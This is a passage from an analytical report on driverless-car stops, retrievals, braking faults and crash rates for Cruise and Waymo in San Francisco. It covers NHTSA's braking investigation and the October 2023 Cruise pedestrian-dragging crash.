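Nicholson also told the hearing that her department handles more than 160,000 calls a year. At that rate, the 55 reports come to about one for every 1,700 calls. She anticipated the objection that this is not many, saying, "if it's your family, it's a lot."

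She also said that most of the incidents on the department's map were in the Tenderloin, the poor central district with the country's busiest fire engine. Koopman and Widen put 11 of the 74 reports in or near the district, a much lower share. That is still a lot for such a small area, and they object to companies testing immature technology on a vulnerable community. The number of emergencies there may explain much of the concentration, since a robotaxi in the Tenderloin meets more fire engines than one elsewhere.

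### What went into Cruise's 177

Prashanthi Raman, the Cruise vice president, told the hearing that "unexpected stop" did not match anything the company tracked, because its cars are designed to stop whenever that is safest. But the company did not expect a car to get stuck after stopping and need a field crew to retrieve it. Cruise found 177 such retrievals in almost 2.1 million driverless miles, or about one every 11,500 miles. Raman conceded that Cruise had put together the records search at short notice and had not checked every record by hand.

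Twenty-six of the retrieved cars had a passenger on board. Cruise presented this as one retrieval for every 79,000 miles "when a passenger was on board". That understates the rate, because Cruise divided all of its roughly 2.1 million miles, including those the cars drove empty, by 26. A fair rate would use only the miles driven with passengers, a figure Cruise did not give.

Cruise attributed the 177 retrievals to four causes. The numbers of events in the table follow from its percentages.

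| Cause, as Cruise classed it | Share | Approximate number | Cruise's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product issues | 54% | 96 | Problems with features such as tablets, windows and doors |
| Unwanted public interactions | 22% | 39 | Tyre slashing, window breaking, other interference |
| Operations | 17% | 30 | Remote staff ordered a stop too early |
| Loss of service | 7% | 12 | The car lost service from Cruise's internal systems |

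None of the four is called perception, prediction or planning. A large number of door problems is plausible, because a departing rider who leaves a door ajar could strand an empty car. But the way crews ended the stops suggests that the list leaves something out. In about 25 per cent of cases, or some 44 retrievals, the crew did not need to touch the car. They moved debris or a blockage, for example, and the car then drove on by itself.

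A car that drives off once someone has cleared the road was probably waiting because its software could find no safe path. A broken tablet would not explain it. The 39 cases of public interference could account for most of these 44 only if people usually left obstacles in front of the cars, but Raman's main examples were slashed tyres and broken windows. So some retrievals probably began with a scene the software could not handle, and Cruise put them under another heading.

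In a further 37 per cent of cases the crew had to interact with the car to get it going again, and in 34 per cent they took it back to a Cruise facility. Cruise had almost no cars towed.

The 17 per cent attributed to remote staff may also include some cases of perception-driven caution, because cars called an adviser when they could not resolve a scene. If the adviser then ordered the car to stay put too soon, the adviser made a mistake, but the car may have called because its system was uncertain. Both companies cited errors by remote advisers when they reviewed sample incidents with the City and County of San Francisco.

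Cruise's figures therefore can't be used to estimate how many retrievals were caused by perception problems, and Cruise didn't publish that number. Perception problems could account for only a few retrievals, or for much of the "product" category if Cruise counted driving software as part of the product.

### Waymo's narrower count

Waymo's David Margines also objected that "unexpected stop" had no agreed definition, and proposed one. Under his definition, a stop counted only if the car reached a minimal risk condition in a place where other road users would probably not expect it, and field staff or emergency crews had to retrieve it. Waymo looked only at trips for public riders, arguing that the commission's job was passenger safety. It found 58 such stops in six months.

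Waymo's 58 events can't be compared directly with Cruise's 177 retrievals, which included empty cars. They are more comparable to the 26 Cruise retrievals with a passenger on board, but comparing rates would require both companies' passenger miles. Waymo said only that its events occurred over "hundreds of thousands" of miles. Its rate would be one event every 3,400 miles if that meant 200,000 miles, or one every 15,500 if it meant 900,000. Cruise's overall rate falls within that range, so the figures given at the hearing don't show which company's cars got stuck more often.

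Margines said more than Cruise about causes, though he gave no percentages. His examples were severe weather, something a passenger or pedestrian had done, and a car that could not find a path before the roadside team arrived. Cruise did not list the last of these, but both companies' cars drove the same streets, so it seems unlikely that only Waymo's had trouble finding a path.

He added that with Waymo's latest software, most of the 58 cars would not have stopped or would have got moving again without a crew. If he was right, most of these stops probably came from problems that better software or better remote help could fix, rather than from broken parts or vandalism.

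Waymo's crews took about 10 minutes on average to retrieve a car. Cruise gave a figure of 14 minutes, apparently also an average, although the transcript garbles the word before it. In the city's records, incidents lasted from minutes to hours. The city could not compare these records with Cruise's response times, because Cruise had blacked those out in the public version of its and GM's answers to NHTSA.

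### 168,000 emergency scenes

Cruise also searched for encounters between its cars and emergency crews at work, and found 168,000 between 1 January and 18 July. It said the cars handled 98 to 99 per cent of these autonomously. In the other 1 to 2 per cent, a car needed help from remote staff. That is 1,680 to 3,360 encounters, or roughly 8 to 17 a day. The staff resolved all but 17 of these over the whole period.

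The success rate depends heavily on what Cruise called an encounter. Its total works out to one encounter for every 12 or 13 miles of driving. Waymo told the same hearing that its cars met an active emergency vehicle about once every 100 miles. Waymo's figure includes driving outside San Francisco, but that can hardly explain an eightfold difference. Cruise more likely included scenes that its cars merely passed. It must also have counted many scenes several times, once for each car, because the fire department handles fewer than 90,000 calls in that length of time. Including easy encounters raises the success rate but doesn't show how well the cars handled harder ones, such as a building fire.

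The cars contacted remote assistance whenever they detected an emergency vehicle, so an adviser was presumably involved in many of the scenes that Cruise said the cars handled "autonomously", and the 1 to 2 per cent were those in which the adviser had to act.

Cruise did not say how long these scenes took to resolve. A scene counted as resolved even if an adviser took half an hour to free the car. Nicholson's complaint that her crews had to look after cars for 30 minutes at a time is therefore consistent with Cruise's figures.

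Before this broader search, Cruise had run a keyword search on the 177 retrievals and found two that involved San Francisco's emergency crews. Cruise said the crews had got around the car in both cases. In as many as 15 of the 17 unresolved scenes, therefore, remote staff could not help and no field crew retrieved the car. Cruise did not explain how those scenes ended. A firefighter may have moved the car, or the car may have driven on once the scene cleared.

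Waymo found that emergency crews were present at four of its 58 events. At two, the crews were routing traffic away from trees that had fallen in a storm, and at the other two they were directing traffic. All four cars had therefore met people redirecting traffic by hand, which the city had named as a particular weakness of driverless cars. Waymo pointed out that the crews' presence did not mean they had been delayed.

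### Why the two sides' lists barely overlapped

Commissioner Darcie Houck asked the companies to reconcile their handful of emergency cases with the fire department's much longer list. Raman replied that all cars stop for many reasons, mostly good ones, and that Cruise had to invent a definition because none existed. Friedlander had already given a better explanation, which was that none of the troubling incidents the city had recently reviewed with the companies was classed as a retrieval or a minimal risk condition.

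Suppose a Cruise car detects a siren it can't locate and stops outside a fire station, blocking an engine inside. A dispatcher sends another engine from further away. After eight minutes, a remote adviser confirms a path and the car drives off. The fire department writes a report, and the city adds it to the log. Cruise doesn't add the stop to its count of 177, because no field crew went to the car. It may not record a minimal risk condition either, because the driving system was running normally throughout and had stopped the car to wait.

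If a rider leaves a door open on a quiet street and the car can't move, a field crew has to come, so Cruise counts a retrieval. The city never hears of it unless a neighbour complains. Cruise's list and the city's list can therefore both be accurate but have almost no events in common.

Cruise counted only retrievals, which favoured stops caused by damage or faults, because a car with a slashed tyre or a jammed door can't leave until somebody arrives. A car that has stopped because it is unsure still works, and it usually leaves when the scene changes or an adviser confirms a path. The count therefore left out most of the stops in which caution was the most likely cause, which partly explains why perception isn't among Cruise's four categories.

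The city was partly responsible for this problem. In its January letter, SFMTA defined unplanned stops as minimal risk conditions in travel lanes and vehicle retrieval events, and asked the state to collect data on both. A company could have supplied all of that data and still reported none of the incidents that the city brought to the summer meetings.

Friedlander's handful of incidents was too small to show what proportion of the almost 600 fell outside the companies' categories.

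The argument over definitions reflected a disagreement about whose harm counted. Passenger safety was the commission's main concern, so Raman stressed that none of the 177 retrievals had hurt a passenger. Koopman, a safety engineer, and Widen, a law professor, argue that this focus is too narrow, because a car that immobilises itself to avoid a crash may transfer risk to someone waiting for an ambulance stuck behind it. They propose that safety engineers count such effects on others as losses, even if nobody in or near the car is hurt.

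### More stops, or more cars and more complaints?

Friedlander told the hearing that things were "not getting better" and that June had been the worst month so far. Cruise said its retrieval rate had fallen continuously during 2023, to one retrieval every 30,000 miles in June. Waymo said its rate in June was 80 per cent lower than earlier in the year. These claims can all be true, because the city was counting incidents and the companies were dividing theirs by a growing number of miles.

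The city logged an average of 14 Cruise incidents a month in the last seven months of 2022 and 38 a month from January to April 2023. The mileage in SFMTA's filing allows a rough check on whether incidents per mile also rose. From June to November 2022, Cruise drove between 370,000 and 430,000 driverless miles, depending on how the permits overlap. The city logged 74 Cruise incidents in those months, or one for every 5,000 to 5,800 miles.

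From January to April 2023 the city logged 154 reports. For the rate per mile to have stayed the same, Cruise would have had to drive about 780,000 to 890,000 miles in those four months. Its total to mid-July was nearly 2.1 million miles. If it had driven the same distance every day, about 1.27 million of those miles would have fallen between January and April. But its fleet was growing, so the real figure was lower, perhaps not far from that range. The most likely explanation is that reports per mile changed little and most of the increase came from more driving.

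Between February and March 2023, reports about Cruise rose from 19 to 59 and reports about Waymo from 10 to 34. SFMTA's *San Francisco Comments on the Draft Resolution Approving Authorization for Waymo* (2023) attributes Waymo's increase to its expanding driverless service, which may well be part of the explanation. But a shared cause outside the cars seems likely too, because reports about both companies roughly tripled in the same month even though their software and fleets were different. That cause could be the March storm, though April was almost as bad, or the public and city staff may have become more willing to report.

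SFist's *SF Says Driverless Car Problems Skyrocketing* (2023) overstated the increase. It cites the San Francisco Chronicle for 30 incidents in February and 96 in March, close to the city's own 29 and 93, and calls this an increase of more than 300 per cent. The March figure was 3.2 times February's, an increase of 220 per cent.

The monthly number of incidents seems to have levelled off after March. The monthly figures add up to about 340 incidents for the two companies by the end of April. If the total had reached almost 600 by early August, about 250 came in the three months after April, or roughly 80 a month, compared with 90 a month in March and April. June may still have been the worst month, but if so, May and July must have been well below it. The city acknowledged in its May filing that some aspects of Cruise's driving might be improving.

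The companies' claims are harder to test, because neither gave monthly figures for events or miles. If Cruise drove its monthly average of about 320,000 miles in June, its rate of one retrieval per 30,000 miles implies about 11 retrievals that month, compared with an average of 27 a month over the whole period. Cruise's data ran to 18 July, but it quoted no rate for July. Waymo did not say which earlier months it was comparing with June.

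Retrievals could also fall without the cars stopping less often. Cruise said it was retraining its remote staff and revising their decision trees so that staff would not order a halt too early. This would reduce retrievals even if the cars became confused just as often. Giving advisers more time to free a car before sending a crew would also reduce retrievals, but it would leave the car in the road for longer.

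### What people wrote to the regulator

Members of the public also sent the commission their views on paid robotaxi service in San Francisco. Nordhoff (2023), in *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)*, analysed 325 comments, totalling 2,283 sentences, submitted between February 2020 and August 2023. Most of the writers seemed to know the cars from encountering them on the street, and only a few described riding in one.

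Nordhoff, a transport researcher at Delft University of Technology, read the comments to identify themes. She then gave each theme a list of keywords and ran a topic model, a program that sorts text by its vocabulary. A sentence counted towards a theme if it contained at least two of that theme's keywords.

Fifty-two sentences were about congestion and traffic flow, a theme that covers cars blocking the road, and 26 were about unpredictable behaviour. The two largest themes, with 76 sentences each, were dangerous conflicts with other road users and the lack of a driver to make eye contact with.

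These counts are better read as a minimum than as a measure of how often people complained about stopping. The keywords for traffic include "block", "stall" and "ambulance", but not "stop", so the method would have missed a sentence saying only that a car had stopped in the middle of the road for ten minutes. It also found no sentences about illegal driving, although Nordhoff quotes several commenters who describe cars running a stop sign or failing to give way. It found one sentence in favour of the cars' safety, although she quotes eight favourable comments.

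The comments themselves are more useful. One person watched a robotaxi pull up behind a fire engine and stop in the middle of a junction, and timed 10 minutes before it backed out. Another was on a number 44 bus stuck behind a stopped car, and gave up waiting after 20 minutes. Several had seen cars stop for no visible reason, and one said no vehicles, objects or pedestrians were in the way.

That last description fits a false positive and a lost connection equally well. Another commenter wrote that when the cars meet an "un-programmed situation, they simply stop". This is close to what engineers mean by a functional insufficiency, but a bystander could only have guessed that this was why a car had stopped.

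The commenters chose to write to a regulator about a disputed decision, and people with a grievance are more likely to do that than people who have noticed nothing wrong, so they weren't a representative sample of San Franciscans either. Supporters also wrote, including one who had taken about fifty rides and several cyclists who felt safer around the cars than around human drivers. Some supporters and critics may have been describing the same caution, because a car that always waits can make a cyclist feel safer and also delay the bus behind it.

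## The federal braking investigation and the crash record

San Francisco officials had to guess why a car had stopped from what could be seen on the street, but NHTSA, the federal regulator, could order Cruise to hand over its logs. On 12 December 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation, PE22-014, into an estimated 242 Cruise vehicles. It covered cars that braked harder than the situation called for and cars that became immobilised, meaning they stopped and did not move off again by themselves.

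In NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022), the notice that opened the case, investigators acknowledged that the two problems seemed distinct but combined them because both made the car an unexpected obstacle. Other drivers might hit it from behind or swerve into oncoming traffic or a bike lane to avoid it. Passengers might have to get out in a lane of moving traffic, or the car might delay an ambulance.

NHTSA had more specific evidence on braking than on immobilised cars. It had three crash reports, and in each a road user approached quickly from behind, the Cruise car braked hard, and the road user ran into its rear. Two of the crashes caused injuries. All three Cruise cars had a human supervisor on board. The immobilised cars were driverless. NHTSA had heard about them from Cruise, the press and San Francisco's transport agencies, but it did not know how many there had been.

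Cruise spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that in all three crashes the car had been responding to aggressive or erratic behaviour by others. According to Press Herald's *U.S. opens probe of Cruise robotaxi braking, clogging traffic* (2022), he explained the blocked traffic by saying that the cars are designed to turn on their hazard lights and stop when they aren't extremely confident about moving. Caution based on what a car perceives can't fully explain the blocked traffic, given the server outage six months earlier.

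### What counted as a hard braking event

NHTSA asked Cruise for two monthly counts covering June 2021 to December 2022. The first included every time the driving system braked at more than 0.4g, or about 3.9 metres per second squared. At that rate, a car doing 25 mph stops in just under three seconds and about 16 metres, which is firm braking but well short of an emergency stop. The second included only the events in which the car was reacting, at least partly, to a road user who was not ahead of it.

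For each event in the narrower set from 2022, NHTSA also requested video, data logs and a timeline starting 30 seconds beforehand. It asked for the path the software had predicted for every road user who influenced the braking, and for the software's confidence in that prediction. The letter's twelve requests focus on braking, and none is for a count of immobilised cars.

The investigation lasted twenty months, and NHTSA also collected data from five other operators of driverless cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), a two-page summary of the findings, closed the case on 20 August 2024. Investigators analysed 7,632 hard braking events and concluded that Cruise cars contributed to 10 crashes. Four of these injured a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist. None of the immobilisations NHTSA reviewed led to a crash or an injury. The summary has no figures for the other five operators,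 so it can't show whether Cruise was unusual.

Ten crashes in 7,632 events is one for every 763, or 0.13 per cent. These figures don't show how many of the events were needless, because NHTSA selected them by thresholds, including the rate of deceleration, without judging whether the braking was appropriate. They would include a hard stop for a child in the road but not gentle braking for a plastic bag. Calculating a rate of needless braking would also require the number of miles driven, which NHTSA requested but left out of its summary. ABC News' *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise* calls the events "reports of hard braking", which makes them sound like complaints, but nearly all of them came from Cruise's data.

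The figure is uncertain even as the share of hard-braking incidents that ended in a crash. NHTSA's table lists 7,626 incidents from Cruise and 10 crash reports, for a total of 7,632 after duplicates are removed. So six of the ten crashes were apparently missing from Cruise's incidents, although another row of the same table lists all ten under Cruise. Whether hard braking ends in a crash also depends on whether someone is close behind, and that risk is the same whether or not the stop was justified.

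Most or all of the four injuries probably happened either with a supervisor in the car or late in the driverless programme. Cruise (2023) reported only one injury crash in its first million driverless miles, which it completed in February 2023. That was the left-turn crash of June 2022, which involved no pedestrian or cyclist.

NHTSA wrote much less about immobilised cars. It judged that the risk depends heavily on where the car stops, and that the automatic hazard lights help others see it. When it opened the investigation, NHTSA planned to assess how often cars became immobilised, for how long and with what consequences. Its closing summary covers only crashes and injuries. It does not mention emergency vehicles, although delays to them were among NHTSA's original concerns.

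The collision near Shrader and Oak Streets, between two private cars passing a disabled Cruise car, seems to contradict the finding. NHTSA either did not review that incident or did not regard the stopped car as the cause.

### Three reasons to brake with someone close behind

Cruise filed recall 24E-067 eleven days before NHTSA closed the case. The filing described a rare fault that occurred when a vehicle or cyclist suddenly came up close behind, and listed three causes.

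A robotaxi may brake unnecessarily for several reasons when a cyclist catches up with it and tries to pass on the right. The software may wrongly predict that the rider will cut in front, and brake for a conflict that would never have happened. The sensors may lose precision because the rider is so close, and fail to show whether the bicycle is beside the bumper or about to touch it. Or the car may react wrongly to a perceived risk on the road ahead that has nothing to do with the cyclist, who is near enough to run into the back of the car.

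All three causes are errors in how the car perceived the scene, predicted what would happen or chose to respond, not broken parts or lost connections. The recall is therefore the strongest official evidence that perception-driven caution made Cruise's cars brake dangerously. It covers only sudden braking with someone close behind, so it isn't evidence about the long stops in junctions and on tram tracks. Cruise didn't publish how many crashes each cause accounted for.

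Cruise identified eight collisions between June 2021 and October 2023 that might be related to the fault. NHTSA counted ten, so Cruise left at least two of NHTSA's crashes off its list.

The recall covered all 1,194 of Cruise's cars in the United States. The remedy was software that Cruise had already written. The company had updated its cars throughout 2023 and while its fleet was off the road from late October 2023 to mid-May 2024. NHTSA noted that the supervised test cars already had the new software and that the driverless cars would get it before returning to service. The driverless cars never returned, so nobody could check how the fix worked in traffic without a driver.

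In February 2024, Cruise gave NHTSA data that, it said, showed unexpected braking was very rare in its cars and much rarer than with human drivers. NHTSA still asked for a recall in July, and Cruise filed one to settle the matter while stating that it did not accept NHTSA's conclusion. The recall report does not include the data or name the human datasets, and the comparison depends on what counted as "unexpected" braking in those datasets. Cruise's claim may have been true, but a car that brakes needlessly less often than people do can still have a fault that its maker can fix.

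Other companies had similar trouble: NHTSA opened an inquiry into the robotaxi company Zoox after sudden braking led to two rear-end crashes.

### False braking with a driver at the wheel

Needless braking also occurs in cars and trucks with a human driver. NHTSA has investigated it in Tesla's driver-assistance systems, which control speed while the driver supervises (*ODI Resume*, 2026), and in the automatic emergency braking on Freightliner and Western Star trucks (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

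| Inquiry | Vehicles | Where the incidents came from | Incidents | Crashes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, PE22-014 | 1,194 | Almost all from Cruise's data on braking above set thresholds | 7,632 | 10 | Recall; closed August 2024 |
| Tesla, PE22002 | 695,000 | Owners' complaints and Tesla's field data | 25,900 | None identified | Closed June 2026 without a recall |
| Freightliner and Western Star, EA25006 | About 250,000 | Complaints and the manufacturer's reports | 347 | 24 | Upgraded to a fuller inquiry in October 2025 |

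Crashes make up 7 per cent of the truck incidents, 0.13 per cent of Cruise's and none of Tesla's. Truck drivers are far more likely to report false braking that ended in a crash than a brief jolt, whereas a log records every event over the threshold. The difference in crash shares therefore does not mean that the trucks are fifty times as dangerous as the robotaxis.

Tesla owners typically described their cars losing 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at motorway speed, with nothing ahead, often on sunny roads with shadows across the surface. Losing 15 mph in two seconds means braking at about 0.34g, which is below the 0.4g threshold in NHTSA's request to Cruise. Tesla's data partly matched the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla changed its software in early 2022, and incidents fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. Complaints had also risen and fallen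 with press coverage, as they may have in San Francisco.

Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported that NHTSA closed the investigation because the demonstrated hazard to drivers was low. The hazard was low in large part because drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. The cars also did not come to a complete stop.

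A driver helps less when the braking is sharp and someone is close behind. The trucks had drivers, but NHTSA's 347 reports still include 24 crashes, 13 alleging injury, and one report with a fatality. Daimler, the manufacturer, said the vast majority of false activations were very brief and slowed the truck by only 5 mph. The three crashes that prompted the Cruise case also happened with a supervisor on board. A driver helps more after the braking, because they can drive off at once.

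NHTSA found that another supplier's braking system, fitted to the same truck models, drew significantly fewer claims than Daimler's own versions. Automatic braking therefore does not have to come with frequent false braking. However, the other supplier's system might also have missed more real hazards, and NHTSA gave no figures on that.

### Cruise's crash rate depends on the human benchmark

Companies usually defend cautious driving by pointing to the crashes it prevents. In 2023 Cruise claimed that its cars had 54 per cent fewer collisions over their first million driverless miles than human drivers in a comparable environment. It also claimed 92 per cent fewer collisions in which its car was the main contributor, and 73 per cent fewer with a meaningful risk of injury.

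The cars had been in 36 collisions. Cruise put the human rate at one collision in fewer than 20,000 miles, or at least 50 per million miles. Fifty-four per cent below 50 is 23, so Cruise apparently left out about 13 of the 36 as too slight for a human driver to have reported. Some adjustment was fair, since the cars' sensors could detect the tap of a hand.

In September 2023 the claimed reduction rose to 65 per cent, according to PR Newswire's *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco*. The increase seems to have come entirely from a new benchmark. Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* puts the human rate at 64.9 crashes per million miles, and 65 per cent below that is again about 23.

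The benchmark came from 5.6 million miles of human ride-hail driving in San Francisco between 2016 and 2018. Research institutes at the University of Michigan and Virginia Tech each tracked a fleet, and some cars belonged to both. Cruise's statistical model combined the two sets of crashes and added an estimate of the crashes the institutes had missed. The resulting crash rate was higher than the rate in either fleet, which was 36.2 per million miles for Michigan's and 50.5 for Virginia Tech's. Cruise also assumed that human drivers are the main contributor to half of the crashes they are in.

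In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), the Berkeley researchers Chen and Shladover independently compared the crash rates of robotaxis and human drivers. They criticised Cruise's benchmark because it may have counted some crashes twice, when records of the same crash in the two datasets did not quite match. They used Uber's reports to the state instead. Uber drivers in San Francisco had 15.5 crashes per million miles in 2020. Waymo's driverless cars had 14.1, and Cruise's had 58.6 when giving free rides and 63.9 when giving paid ones.

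Those Cruise rates are probably too high. Chen and Shladover divided 44 crashes by about 727,000 miles for a period ending in August 2023, but Cruise had passed a million driverless miles that February and reported almost 2.1 million more for 2023 up to mid-July. The mileage filed with the state evidently covered only some of the driving, and the crash count may have covered more of it.

Cruise's record of 36 collisions in a million miles doesn't have that mismatch. It is more than twice Uber's rate, almost the same as the Michigan fleet's and a little over half of Cruise's final benchmark. Whether Cruise's cars crashed more or less often than human drivers therefore depends mainly on which human drivers they are compared with. Uber's rate is probably too low, because drivers don't report every scrape, while Cruise had to.

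That difference in reporting does not explain the gap between Cruise and Waymo, because both had to follow the same federal rule in the same city. Cruise's rate, at 36 per million, was still about two and a half times Waymo's. But Waymo's figure is based on only 14 crashes, and Chen and Shladover considered the driverless samples too small for firm conclusions about safety.

### Waymo's crash record

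By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, enough for a much firmer comparison with human drivers. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95 per cent fewer causing serious injury or death.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo developed the method and published it in peer-reviewed journals. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human* found 85 per cent fewer injury crashes over 7.14 million miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* extended the work to 56.7 million miles and split the crashes into eleven types. The latest totals use the same approach but appear on Waymo's website, not in a journal.

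The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, checked the crash record independently. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' crash narratives from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer of these reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

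The advantage was much smaller in San Francisco, at 35 per cent, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo's figure for the city is 90 per cent, but it covers injury crashes up to 2026. Waymo also weights its human benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most, while IIHS compared them with drivers across the wider urban area. IIHS judged 50 of Cruise's crashes serious enough to report, but could not calculate a crash rate because it had no mileage for Cruise.

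Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40 per cent less often than they hit human-driven cars. If Waymo's cars often braked without good reason, these crashes should be more common, not less. Waymo's cars also ran into the back of other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human-driven cars did. Needless braking may still have caused some of the remaining crashes. In Waymo's latest data, rear-end crashes made up about half of all its injury crashes. They were down only 48 per cent, the smallest fall among the types with a significant change, compared with 96 per cent for crashes between vehicles at junctions.

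*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) looked instead at what cars were doing when they crashed. Its driverless crashes dated from 2021 to 2024, and about four-fifths involved Waymo cars. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the driverless car was standing still in 65 per cent of cases, against 6 per cent for human-driven vehicles in the same position. When one vehicle turned into another's path, the shares were 42 and 5 per cent. The figures don't show whether a stationary car had stopped sensibly to let a bad driver pass or was blocking a lane. They also describe only the mix of crashes, not how often crashes happen.

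Jang acknowledges that abrupt braking could lead other vehicles to hit driverless cars more often, but sees no sign of it, because driverless cars were no more likely than human-driven cars to be stationary when hit from behind. This is a weak test, because a car that brakes sharply may still be moving when the vehicle behind hits it. Driverless cars were stationary less often than human-driven ones in these crashes, 52 per cent of the time against 65.

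### Harms that crash data leave out

When Waymo compares its crash record with that of human drivers, it includes crashes in which another vehicle hits one of its cars that has stopped in the road. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because the human benchmark comes from police records, which do not list untouched vehicles. This keeps the comparison even, but it would exclude a crash like the one near Shrader and Oak. The federal order on crash reports does cover crashes to which a driverless car allegedly contributed without contact, as long as the company learns of them.

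The crash categories used by Teoh and colleagues also can't separate a justified stop from a needless one. If a robotaxi stops hard for a pedestrian and the car behind hits it, they don't class the crash as involving a pedestrian, since nobody on foot was hit. That is sensible for comparison with police data. The federal order's damage threshold for reporting also rose in June 2025, so light bumps from behind, a likely result of needless braking at city speeds, often no longer have to be reported.

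Crash data do not measure delay. The 140 people on the tram at Carl and Cole would not appear in any crash rate, nor would a patient in a delayed ambulance. Human drivers cause the same kinds of delay when they double-park or block a junction, and the human benchmarks leave those out too. A fleet could therefore have far fewer crashes than human drivers and still hold up more buses and ambulances per mile.

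## The October 2023 dragging: a car that moved when it should have stayed

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise car ran over a woman in downtown San Francisco and stopped. It then drove about 20 feet to pull over, dragging her underneath. She survived with severe injuries. This is the only Cruise event with a published engineering inquiry into why the car stopped and moved when it did.

Cruise hired two firms to investigate. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, examined what the company had told regulators, using 88 interviews and more than 205,000 documents. Cruise released both reports in January 2024, with much of Exponent's technical detail blacked out.

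Neither firm was a neutral investigator. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included GM, and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but not GM's. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, advises readers to presume that a law firm paid by Cruise would resolve ambiguities in Cruise's favour, but he still considers the basic facts accurate enough to learn from.

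### The first impact

At 9:29 p.m. the Cruise car, with nobody inside, was waiting at a red light to cross Market Street. A Nissan with a human driver was waiting in the lane to its left. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross at the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She cleared the Cruise car's lane but stopped in the Nissan's, apparently because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

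The Nissan hit her without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof for 1.7 seconds, and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Nissan's driver fled. The times below come from Exponent, and Koopman read the first two speeds from its graphs.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crossing | About 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | About 13.5 mph |
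| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | Its front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| +1.78 | It comes to a first stop | 0 |
| +1.83 | It sets off again to pull over | Rises to 7.7 mph |
| +8.8 | It comes to rest, about 20 feet further on | 0 |

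The Cruise car detected the woman more than 38 seconds before it hit her. It sped up the whole time she was in its lane, because its software correctly predicted that she would leave the lane before the car arrived. Koopman argues that the car may still have broken California's traffic code, which requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crossing. A slower car would also have had more time to react to what came next.

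Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the Cruise car's software forecast paths that put the two on course to collide. But it used those forecasts only to check whether either would get in the Cruise car's way. According to Exponent, it did not check whether they might hit each other.

After the Nissan struck her, the software tracked her only intermittently. It last labelled her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. The car still braked because it detected something in the space ahead, but it had slowed by only 0.5 mph at impact.

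When it released the reports, Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her". Exponent was more careful, writing that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the system had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. However, Exponent also calculated that a brake command 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided contact. She landed in the lane at that moment, so a car that waited for her to land would have had to react instantly. But the Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds earlier, and a car that braked for that collision would have had more than enough time to stop.

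A human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. Exponent allows 2 to 3 seconds for a driver to react to an unexpected hazard at night and just over a second more to stop. The total is longer than the 2.9 seconds between the two impacts.

Koopman relates the half-second between the pedestrian's landing and the car's braking to a trade-off between false alarms and slow reactions. A car that braked the moment anything entered its lane would have hit her more gently, if at all. It would presumably also brake more often for things that don't matter and risk being hit from behind, which is the risk that led to NHTSA's braking investigation.

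### Why the car drove on

When a Cruise car detected a collision, its software estimated how badly someone might be hurt and chose a manoeuvre to match. The published parts of Exponent's report give two of the inputs: the kind of object the car hit and the side of the car that hit it.

For the first input, the software treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a person, so losing the label "pedestrian" made no difference at this stage.

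The second input was wrong. To locate the impact, the software looked up the woman's tracked position just before contact. By then she was so low and close that the car's lidar sensors could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The tracked position did not match where she was, and the software recorded a side impact.

A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The software treated a side impact as less severe and responded with an "outermost lane stop", in which the car pulls over to the edge of the road. Pulling over would make sense if another car had scraped the robotaxi's door, but here a person was under the front of the robotaxi.

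Exponent names the false side impact as the root cause and an error in the car's stored map as a contributing factor. The car was already in the outermost lane, beside a cycle lane marked off by flexible posts, so it met the location requirement for the manoeuvre. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the position and looked for another. With a correct map, the car might have stayed where it was despite the false side impact. Koopman replies that map errors are inevitable and that a safe system has to tolerate them.

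The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then moved again. Its left-side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. Her body resisted the car's motion enough to set off the traction control.

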